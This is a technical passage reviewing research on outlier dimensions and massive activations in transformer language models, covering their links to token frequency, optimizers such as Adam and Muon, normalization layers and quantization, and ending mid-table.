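In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in six dimensions. Dettmers and colleagues described a "phase shift" between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. Ordinary 8-bit methods failed at the same scale, so the researchers kept these few dimensions in 16-bit arithmetic.

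The jump is not strong evidence of a sudden change with model size, because the models on either side of it, GPT-J and the larger Fairseq model, came from different developers who used different software. The Fairseq family has no model between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the change within that family could have been gradual. Dettmers and colleagues found that the spread looked smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, and suggested that size was only one of several factors.

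Later training experiments support that suggestion. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied training settings such as weight decay and number format. With the best settings they found, a 52-billion-parameter model lost about a quarter of a percent of its performance in 8-bit arithmetic. They concluded that outlier dimensions are not an inherent product of scale. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), a version of the paper by He and colleagues, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with a modified architecture matched the loss of a standard model while its kurtosis stayed below 10.

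Current models differ a lot in how strong their outlier dimensions are. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension held about 9 percent of the total variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17 percent across models. The calculation subtracts each dimension's mean, so it leaves out any constant part.

### Token frequency

A few words, such as "the", make up a large share of any text, and several results connect outlier dimensions to this imbalance. Puccetti and colleagues ran BERT-base on Wikipedia text and correlated the magnitude of each outlier dimension with the input token's frequency in the training data. The correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers, far higher than for random dimensions.

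A dimension's correlation with frequency is not always strongest in the layers where removing the dimension does the most harm. For dimension 381, both effects peaked in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removal hurt masked-word prediction most near the final layers. Correlation with frequency therefore can't by itself explain why the model depends on dimension 308.

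To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained a smaller BERT three times from the same starting point, changing how often tokens appeared:

| Training text | MNLI accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator marker after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Separator marker only once per 256 tokens | 79.2 | 47.4 | 31.8 |
| Marker after every sentence, many common tokens replaced with rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 | 2.4 |

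Flattening the frequencies nearly eliminated the effect, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the replacements also corrupted the text and produced a worse model, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain the result instead. The middle row also fits the hypothesis poorly. The separator is one of the most common tokens, yet making it about ten times rarer made the outlier more damaging. They suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

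Macocco and colleagues provide stronger evidence, though about a different relationship, because they studied the tokens a model predicts rather than the ones it reads. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and had it predict the next token. The unmodified Pythia-12B predicted 7,504 distinct tokens. With its 36 outlier dimensions set to zero, it predicted 11,116 and chose common tokens less often. With all its other dimensions set to zero instead, it predicted only 195 distinct tokens, and 15,272 of its 50,000 predictions were "the". It was still right 4.7 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.1 percent when it kept 36 random dimensions instead.

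The last step of the model explains how this works. A model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden state h with a vector $w_v$ for that token, and this sum splits into two parts:

$$h \cdot w_v = \sum_{j \in O} h_j w_{v,j} + \sum_{j \notin O} h_j w_{v,j},$$

where O is the set of outlier dimensions. In Pythia-12B, the first sum adds about 5 to the score of "the", even in passages where the model correctly predicts "States". The model gets "States" right because the other 5,084 dimensions favour it by more. The outlier dimensions thus act like a constant vote for common words, which the rest of the model overrides when the context calls for something else.

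This pattern held in five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the scores, and in a 12-billion-parameter StableLM model, removing them made the predictions less varied. Puccetti and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often after losing its outliers. Macocco and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in architecture and in how outliers are defined. The choice of layers probably matters too, because Puccetti and colleagues removed dimensions throughout the model, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer. Most of the outliers in that layer were not outliers in earlier layers.

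### Task information

Rudman and colleagues tested whether a single outlier dimension was enough to perform a classification task. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each model and task, they took the dimension with the highest variance and classified each sentence by whether its value in that dimension was above or below a threshold.

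| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Highest-variance dimension | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| ALBERT | 85.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7 | 75.0 | 81.9 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 69.4 | 82.2 |
| RoBERTa | 88.2 | 71.2 | 87.7 |

GPT-2 scored 91.7 percent on film reviews with one number per sentence and 91.8 percent with all 768. In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest outlier did much worse, but another high-variance dimension did nearly as well as the full model.

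Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions can encode task knowledge. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they chose the dimensions after fine-tuning and by their variance on the task's own sentences. If training pushes positive reviews to +a in some dimension and negative ones to −a, that separation alone adds a² to the variance. A dimension that separates the classes will therefore tend to look like an outlier, whatever it did before. In BERT, the number of outlier dimensions across all tasks rose from 2 before fine-tuning to 62 after it. GPT-2 supports their view better, because its three highest-variance dimensions were the same before and after. Even so, the GPT-2 result shows that existing outlier dimensions came to encode the label during fine-tuning, not that they held information about film reviews beforehand. The largest model in the study had 410 million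 parameters, and Rudman and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

### Artefacts or useful mechanisms

Timkey and van Schijndel argued that rogue dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions, although they dominate measures of similarity between vectors. The removal experiments make it hard to regard these dimensions as useless in general. Still, the low-outlier models trained by Ahmadian and colleagues and by He and colleagues suggest that models often depend on outlier dimensions they could have done without.

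Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, offer an explanation that fits both findings. They found persistently large dimensions, which they call "residual sinks", in Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. In Qwen3-Next, dimension 1572 was consistently larger than any other, although no activation exceeded 38.5. GPT-OSS had residual sinks but no massive activations, which supports treating the two as separate phenomena.

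Qiu and colleagues propose that a large column shrinks the other entries in each row through RMSNorm. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters that they trained, the outlier was dimension 304, and its learned gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1. Suppose a row has 4,095 entries of magnitude 1 and one of 60. RMSNorm scales the ordinary entries to 0.73, a 27 percent reduction, and the outlier to 44. A gain of 0.004 then cuts the outlier to 0.18, so it contributes almost nothing itself.

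Such a column can be useful even if its value never changes. If the ordinary entries double from 1 to 2, their normalized values rise from 0.73 to 0.91. Without the outlier, the normalized values would be 1 in both cases, and the next block would receive the same input for both rows.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by training two-billion-parameter models with different ways of rescaling. Their baseline used gated attention, which suppresses most massive activations and so isolates the persistent columns. It had a maximum activation of 2,800 and a loss of 1.957. Capping the residual stream at 10 raised the loss to 1.960. Adding a small gate after each normalization, which lets the model scale entries down directly, reduced the maximum to 430 and the loss to 1.951. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the same gate raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. The differences in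 loss are small, but they fit the view that the rescaling is useful and that a large column is only one way to achieve it. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why models benefit from the rescaling.

This mechanism can coexist with the one that favors common words, because the two have opposite effects on the gains. In the model with dimension 304, the gains suppress the outlier before it reaches the next block. In Pythia-12B, Macocco and colleagues found that unusually large gains and biases in the final LayerNorm boost many of the outlier dimensions just before the model computes its logits. A large column in the middle of a model may therefore have little in common with one at the end besides its size.

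## Why large values line up with single coordinates

A model could use one strong direction to favor common words, for instance, but that doesn't explain why the direction would run along dimension 308 of BERT-base rather than across all 768 dimensions. The function a transformer computes doesn't depend on which directions serve as its coordinate axes, so one would expect no coordinate to stand out.

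### The argument that no coordinate should be special

Each block reads a token's vector x from the residual stream through a full matrix and writes its result back through another:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where σ stands for the nonlinear steps in between. Every number that σ receives is a weighted sum of all d entries of x, and the block can write to any mixture of coordinates as easily as to a single one.

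Now choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) spells out the substitution:

$$\tilde{x} = Qx, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}Q^\top, \qquad \tilde{W}_{\text{out}} = Q\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The nonlinear steps receive $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{in}}x$, as before, and the block's output becomes QF(x). Adding this to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), the original result rotated by Q. The next block can undo the rotation in the same way. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, points out that the equivalence is exact only if the embeddings, all the blocks and the final scoring matrix share one rotation. Under that condition, the new model makes the same predictions on every text, although nearly all the numbers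 in its residual stream have changed.

Normalization complicates this a little. RMSNorm divides by a vector's length, which a rotation preserves, and its per-dimension gains can be folded into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) notes that neither the mean subtraction nor the gains commute with an arbitrary rotation.

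If we ignore those details, a model and all its rotated copies have the same training loss. If training picks among the copies arbitrarily, a strong feature should lie along a random direction, and Elhage and colleagues expect it to add only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its strength to each coordinate. Outlier dimensions contradict that expectation, so something must break the symmetry. It could be part of the architecture, the computer's arithmetic, or the training procedure.

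### What the rotation experiments ruled out

Elhage and colleagues showed that their model had a privileged basis by applying a random rotation, which lowered row kurtosis to almost exactly 3, as described earlier. A rotation preserves the lengths of token vectors and the angles between them, so the heavy tails must come from how the data is positioned relative to the axes. They also warned that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that a basis is unprivileged, and this caveat applies to every later experiment in which a change to training lowers kurtosis to 3.

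To find the cause, the researchers first removed LayerNorm's dependence on coordinates. They dropped the mean subtraction and replaced the separate gain for each coordinate with a single learned scale, so that normalization gave equivalent results in any rotated coordinate system. The model learned equally well, and the tails of its activations were, if anything, heavier.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding error as another explanation. Adding a small floating-point number to a large one can lose part of the small one, so it could help a model to keep strong features in their own coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues multiplied every matrix of a trained model by a random rotation or its transpose. The loss, about 3.02 before the change, rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between training runs with different random starting points. A trained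 model therefore doesn't need its original coordinates to make predictions.

Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation throughout, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both performed about as well as the original.

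| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates of the feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | far above 3 | same coordinates |
| One shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the original |
| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

With the shared rotation, the model adds up its running vectors in one set of coordinates and stores its weights in another. The heavy tails appeared in the coordinates where the weights are stored. This is strong evidence against the rounding explanation, which predicts heavy tails in the coordinates where the model adds large and small contributions together.

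With independent rotations, the tails nearly disappeared. A coordinate that one layer's weights favor is then a random direction for every other layer, so the effects can't accumulate across layers. Large outliers evidently arise only when many layers share the same axes.

The leading remaining explanation was Adam, the algorithm that trained the models, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues did not test this directly and said that an unidentified mechanism could still be involved.

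### How Adam depends on the coordinates

At each training step, an optimizer receives the gradient g, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and uses it to change the weights w. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g,$$

where η is the learning rate. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that SGD respects rotations. If R rotates the weights, it also rotates the gradient to Rg, and the step from Rw leads to Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg). Training in rotated coordinates therefore yields the same model, rotated.

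Adam instead keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

The squaring and the division apply to each entry separately, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The usual version also corrects m and v for starting at zero. On the first step, the corrected averages are g and g², so every weight moves by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of its gradient.

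Rotating the coordinates can change the direction Adam moves, even when the loss surface and starting point stay the same. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient is (1, 0.1). SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, while Adam's first step is (−η, −η), which moves both equally. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again steps by (−η, −η). In the original coordinates, that step is (−1.41η, 0), so the second weight doesn't move.

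*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient entry. Rotating a vector and then squaring its entries generally gives a different result from squaring first and rotating afterwards. However, if the rotation only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs, Adam's updates are reordered or flipped in the same way. Adam therefore favors the axes as a group without favoring any particular axis.

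This fits the fact that outliers appear in different dimensions in different training runs, such as 308 and 381 in one BERT and 674 in another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m and found that the rotation mapping one run's residual stream onto another's looked like a random draw. The evidence includes the rotation's distance from the identity matrix and the spread of its eigenvalues. A random shuffle of the coordinates would give nearly the same values for both, so these two statistics show that the runs don't share coordinates, but each run could still have special coordinates of its own.

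Singh also tested Adam on pairs of small transformers. The two members of a pair computed the same function, but their query and key matrices differed by a rotation inside each attention head. After one step of Adam, their attention scores differed 10,000 times more than those of two models that started $10^{-7}$ apart. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 percent. Pairs trained with SGD, or with a version of Adam that shares a single v among all weights, drifted apart no more than rounding would explain. *Directions That Don't Drift* similarly found that the choice of coordinates changed AdamW's solution by about as much as the size of the weights themselves. (AdamW is the common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.)

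These experiments establish that Adam depends on the coordinates, but they concern rotations within attention and don't explain why a few coordinates of the residual stream become enormous. A plausible explanation is that the ratio m/√v approaches 1 whenever a weight's gradient keeps the same sign, even if the gradient is tiny. If the gradients for a single coordinate's weights were weak but steady, Adam would then move those weights at nearly the full learning rate, whereas SGD would hardly move them. Kaul et al. found that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models act on the outlier dimensions, such as the weights that write to them. He et al. leave a full mathematical theory to future work.

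Adam's dependence on coordinates also helps training. Maes and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 while running Adam in rotated coordinates. Randomly rotating all the parameters together slowed training by 16 percent. Random rotations only among the weights that feed the same output neuron did not slow it, and rotations computed from the gradients made it faster than in the original coordinates.

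### Replacing the optimizer

If Adam causes the alignment, training without it should remove the outliers. Kaul and colleagues tested this by training a series of 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models, varying the optimizer and two parts of the architecture. In the table, "gains" are RMSNorm's learned scales, and "modified" softmax adds 1 to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can sum to less than one.

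| Optimizer | Gains | Softmax | Row kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per dimension | modified | 230 | 26.6 |
| Adam | single | modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | single | modified | 71 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | single | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | single | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | single | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per dimension | modified | 381 | 26.7 |
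| OrthoAdam | single | standard | 323 | 27.3 |

RMSProp divides by √v as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient, and it still produced outliers. The two SGD models had almost none. Plain SGD gave a much worse model, but SGD with momentum, which does average the gradient, reached a better perplexity than Adam after eight times as many steps, so its low kurtosis can't be explained by it having learned less. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, kurtosis also passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 3 with SGD with momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

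Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam to keep Adam's speed. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's averaging and division to the result, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. The rescaling is as strong as before but no longer follows the model's axes. Kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, and perplexity barely worsened.

The Shampoo optimizer computes a rotation from the history of the gradients, and SOAP runs Adam in the rotated coordinates. Bobby He and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models with AdamW and with AdaFactor, another method that rescales each weight separately, and then ran both methods in Shampoo's coordinates. The rotated versions of both produced much smaller outliers. Weakening Adam's rescaling by raising ε from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, which mostly affects weights whose v is small, also reduced kurtosis. Lowering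 the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced it too, without slowing training.

Muon does not rescale individual weights. It takes the singular value decomposition of a layer's gradient matrix (in practice a running average), $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, and replaces all the nonzero singular values with 1, so the update is $UV^\top$. If a rotation of the residual stream turns $G$ into $GQ^\top$, the update rotates in the same way and becomes $UV^\top Q^\top$. Singh shows that any rule that uses only the current gradient and respects such rotations must have the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$ for some matrix function $H$. Muon has this form, with $H = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}$ when the inverse exists, but Adam's first step, which keeps only the signs of $G$, does not.

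Muon is also fast enough for training large models. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured training speeds of 98 percent of Adam's with Muon and 76 percent with Shampoo. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and reported excess kurtosis, so 3 has been added to their values in the next table to convert them to kurtosis.

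| Optimizer | Gains | Embedding projection | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per dimension | no | 1,822 | 11.4 | about 100,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | one per dimension | no | 1,578 | 11.4 | 934 |
| Muon throughout | one per dimension | no | 364 | 11.7 | about 1,000,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | one per dimension | yes | 706 | 12.3 | 100 |
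| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | single | no | 70 | 11.2 | 43 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | single | yes | 3.04 | 11.2 | 19 |

Switching the main optimizer to Muon barely reduced kurtosis, partly because Adam still trained the embeddings. This is a common choice because Muon is slower for such large matrices. Every later table of activations includes the embeddings, so outliers that form there spread through the whole model. The embedding projection, an extra d × d matrix placed after the embeddings and again before the final scores, can mix these outliers into other dimensions. Only the combination of Muon, a single gain and the projection kept kurtosis near 3 throughout training. Park and colleagues then trained a model with that combination on a trillion tokens, and no outliers developed. With 4-bit weights and activations, it averaged 35.7 percent on ten benchmarks, compared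 with 26.5 percent for an Adam-trained model of the same size.

### What the gains contribute

The results on gains look contradictory at first. Elhage et al. saw no improvement when they replaced LayerNorm's separate gains with a single scale, and He et al. measured their highest kurtosis with a version of RMSNorm that had no learned gains. But in Park et al.'s models, switching to a single gain reduced kurtosis from 1,578 to 70.

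The difference is that the first two experiments used Adam, and the third used mostly Muon. Per-dimension gains can also break the rotation symmetry. They can be folded into the next matrix after training, but during training they are d separate weights, each attached to one coordinate. Changing one alters how strongly the whole next block responds to that coordinate. If either the optimizer or the gains can single out coordinates, removing only one of them will often not be enough.

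Kaul and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. With Adam, replacing separate gains with a single gain reduced kurtosis only from 230 to 140. OrthoAdam brought it down to 3.0 with a single gain, but with separate gains it reached 381, higher than with Adam. The paper names adaptive optimizers as the primary cause of large activations, though its results suggest that OrthoAdam works only with a single gain.

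The type of softmax also matters. OrthoAdam with standard softmax gave a kurtosis of 323, although neither that softmax nor a single gain favors any coordinate. In longer training runs of models with a single gain, Kaul and colleagues measured the first token separately. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone reduced the kurtosis of later tokens from 142 to 20, but that of the first token only from 515 to 446. In a Llama-style model of the same size, it had no effect on either. OrthoAdam combined with the modified softmax brought later tokens to about 7 in both models, and the first token to 10 in GPT-2 and 4 in the Llama-style model. Randomly rotating the gradients is evidently not always enough by itself, and Kaul and colleagues don't explain why it had no effect in the Llama-style model.

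### Why normalization matters even without gains

Normalization also seems to influence how large the outliers grow, apart from the effect of any gains. He et al. designed a block without the usual normalization layers. It scales down its output before adding it to the residual stream and, to keep training stable, limits the attention scores, usually by normalizing queries and keys. Trained with Adam, a 1.2-billion-parameter model using this block matched a standard model's perplexity of 13.9. Its kurtosis peaked at about 20, while the standard model's exceeded 1,000 in the worst layer. The 7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, whose kurtosis stayed below 10, also used this block. A standard model of that size averaged over 600 across layers. Raising Adam's ε kept the standard model below 10 as well, but at that size it slowed learning considerably.

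Since normalization without gains treats all directions alike, its effect must be indirect. He et al. propose that it works through the similarity between tokens, which they call signal propagation. Their argument uses the identity, introduced with RMS kurtosis, that the squared entries of the second-moment matrix M sum to the average squared dot product between tokens.

Suppose normalization gives each of the T token vectors a squared length of d. The average squared dot product over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself, is d²/T if the vectors are all at right angles and d² if they are identical. This average equals the sum of all squared entries of M, the d × d matrix of coordinate products averaged over tokens. RMS kurtosis is the sum of only the squared diagonal entries, divided by d, so it can't exceed d/T in the first case but can be as high as d in the second.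 More similar tokens therefore leave more room for outlier dimensions.

The identity doesn't force outliers to appear, though, because the off-diagonal entries of M can make up the sum instead. He et al. acknowledge that their argument is not fully rigorous for this reason, although they prove a version of it for Gaussian features. For example, RMS kurtosis is d if every token has the vector (√d, 0, …, 0), but 1 if every token has (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation turns one of these vectors into the other without changing how similar the tokens are. The identity can therefore explain when large values are possible, but not why they line up with coordinates. In the experiments, the strength of the link between similarity and outliers depended on whether the optimizer rescaled each weight separately, as one would expect if the optimizer caused the alignment.

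### Adam alone or Adam with normalization

To compare the two influences, He et al. varied both in the same experiment, training 125-million-parameter models and later converting them to 8-bit arithmetic. Each pair of rows below differs only in the optimizer. The gated models are standard models modified so that attention heads can switch off their own output.

| Architecture | Optimizer | RMS kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
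|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with LayerNorm | Adam | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Standard, with LayerNorm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention, with LayerNorm | Adam | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention, with LayerNorm | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Without the usual normalization | Adam | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Without the usual normalization | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

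In the standard architecture, SOAP reduced kurtosis by a factor of 12, and removing normalization reduced it by a factor of 5. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 50, so each change helped even when the other was present. In the paper's main comparison, 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4 in the standard model trained with Adam's default settings, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 in the best combination. However, the standard model also had a lower learning rate and used dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. The 63.4 figure is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 50 across three random choices of the data used to set the 8-bit scales.

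Kurtosis was again only loosely related to the damage. In another run of the standard model, raising ε lowered kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 while 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216.

He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each block and optimizers that rescale weights one by one. This explains more of the evidence than Adam alone does. Adam's rescaling is enough to make coordinates special, since outliers appear even when normalization has no preferred axes. But Park and colleagues' models also had large outliers with Muon when each coordinate had its own gain, and the model without the usual normalization had only modest outliers with Adam. Park and colleagues didn't train a model that combined Adam with both a single gain and the embedding projection, so we can't tell from their results how much of the final improvement came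 from Muon.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the combined account. With SOAP, kurtosis was only 5.1 in the standard model with LayerNorm, so separate gains are not always enough to produce large outliers. Shampoo respects rotations in Singh's analysis, yet it produced the highest max-to-median ratios of six optimizers in the models that Vlassis and colleagues trained with ordinary RMSNorm. They measured near the end of the network, where He and colleagues rarely found the most extreme outliers, so the two groups may have measured different things. Higher learning rates raised the ratio for all six optimizers.

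Scaling choices elsewhere in the architecture may matter too. *μnit Scaling* (2025) presents a recipe for training in 8-bit arithmetic and compares the resulting models with standard ones at 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The standard models had outliers in the inputs to their attention and feed-forward blocks at every size, while the models trained with the recipe had none there. The paper does not identify the mechanism.

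## Massive activations: a few enormous values on a few tokens

The outlier dimensions that Dettmers and colleagues counted had typical values between about 7 and 58 in magnitude. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues described are far larger and much rarer: above 100 in magnitude and at least about 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. This table ranks the magnitudes in one hidden state from each of three models. (Mixtral-8x7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks.)

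| Rank | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| 2nd | 1,547 | 781 | 5,296 |
| 3rd | 802 | 51 | 1,015 |
| 4th | 477 | 51 | 468 |
| 5th | 157 | 47 | 303 |
| 10th | 46 | 44 | 183 |
| 100th | 11 | 17 | 91 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Sun and colleagues describe the definition as loose. For LLaMA2-13B the exact thresholds hardly matter, since no value lies between 51 and 781. Mixtral has no such gap, so its number of massive activations depends on the thresholds. Its fifth-largest value barely reaches 1,000 times the median, and its tenth-largest is well over 100 but only about 600 times the median.

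### Where they occur

To locate these values, Sun and colleagues ran the models on 100 passages of 4,096 tokens each.

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | the first token, and the first period or newline | from layer 2 to about layer 30 of 32 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | the first token only | from layer 4 of 40 until near the end |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | the first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | from the early layers until near the end |

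In LLaMA2-13B, the first token has massive activations whatever word it is. In LLaMA2-7B, a passage usually has four, two on the first token and two on the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-70B, where values exceed 15,000, some numerals also have massive activations, but only in certain contexts, such as dates. The values appear abruptly, within a single layer in the two smaller models, and then stay nearly constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream and a few late blocks add almost exactly opposite values.

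The large values on a token also keep a nearly fixed ratio. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest in magnitude averaged 2,557 and −1,507 over the 100 passages, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. Each standard deviation is 5.5 percent of its mean's magnitude, as expected if the two values grow and shrink in proportion.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions mostly leaves the values and positions of its massive activations unchanged, though it removed them from Mixtral's newline tokens. The types of token that have massive activations follow a less reliable pattern. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues found them on ordinary words, such as "polished" and "cold", in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models.

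### Comparison with outlier dimensions

Sun and colleagues also applied Dettmers and colleagues' thresholds to the two smaller LLaMA2 models, requiring a dimension to pass on more than 90 of the 100 passages. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

The thresholds explain part of this result. To qualify, a dimension must reach a magnitude of 6 on at least 6 percent of tokens, or about 246 in a passage of 4,096. One or two enormous values aren't enough, so dimension 1415 would qualify only if it were also large on many ordinary tokens, and the lack of overlap shows that it isn't.

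Outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in the same column, as they do in GPT2-Medium. A search for outlier dimensions based on parameters, like Kovaleva and colleagues' search in BERT, could also select a dimension that has massive activations. For example, dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B has massive activations, and earlier work had found an extreme normalization weight there. Setting that weight to zero ruined the model.

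Sun and colleagues found massive activations on a few image patches in large versions of the image models CLIP and DINOv2. A model of the same size trained by another method, MAE, had none, but its values in dimension 927 were large on every patch.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

The removal experiments on outlier dimensions replaced values with zero, so they couldn't distinguish the effect of losing a constant from the effect of losing information. To test this for massive activations, Sun and colleagues overwrote the values once, at the layer where they first appear, with either zero or their averages over the 100 passages. The rest of the model then ran as usual.

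| Change | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing a few massive activations left both models no better than chance in average accuracy across five multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score about 40 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

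The models failed when their massive activations were set to zero, but performed as well as before when the values were fixed at their means. Fixed values can't carry information about a particular text, so the models evidently weren't using massive activations for that purpose. The means came from a different collection of text than the tests, so the same constants work for new passages. A massive activation thus acts like a bias, the constant b in a formula such as y = Wx + b, except that the model computes it while running instead of storing it as a parameter.

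RMSNorm is the main reason a standard deviation of 141 makes no difference, even though ordinary activations are around 0.2. Suppose a row has the two average values from LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, and ordinary entries with a median magnitude of 0.2. Its root mean square is about 46, so before any gains the next block receives 55 and −32 in the two large dimensions and about 0.004 elsewhere. If both large values grow by 5.5 percent, so does the root mean square, and the block still receives 55 and −32.

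Setting both to zero has a much larger effect than removing a constant. The root mean square falls to about 0.3, so the typical normalized entry rises from 0.004 to about 0.7. Entries that RMSNorm had scaled to nearly zero now make up the whole input, and the block receives a vector unlike any it received for that token during training.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, therefore argue that the constant is the token's whole normalized vector rather than the individual large numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, the variance of each normalized entry across inputs was about 0.0001 for spike tokens (those with massive activations) and about 1 for ordinary tokens. The researchers replaced the spike token's vector with a precomputed average and measured no loss in performance. They also found that a model can have several of these constant vectors, and that each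 spike token matches one of them.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports similar stability in Qwen3-4B. That model has no special start-of-text token, so its first token is an ordinary word that differs between inputs. But after the massive activation appears, the token's vector has almost the same length and direction for every input tested, and it keeps them through the middle layers.

If a spike token's vector is nearly constant, it can carry little information about the word itself. Sun and colleagues suggest that this explains which tokens models use for massive activations. The first token is visible from every later position, and punctuation carries little meaning that could be lost. They also suggest that massive activations appear only after a few layers because the model first has to move the token's meaning elsewhere. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments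 didn't test them.

### Models that can do without them

Sun and colleagues called massive activations indispensable based on tests of two LLaMA2 models and one image model. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 18 language models and found massive activations in 17. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text before and after setting these activations to zero.

| Effect | Models |
|---|---|
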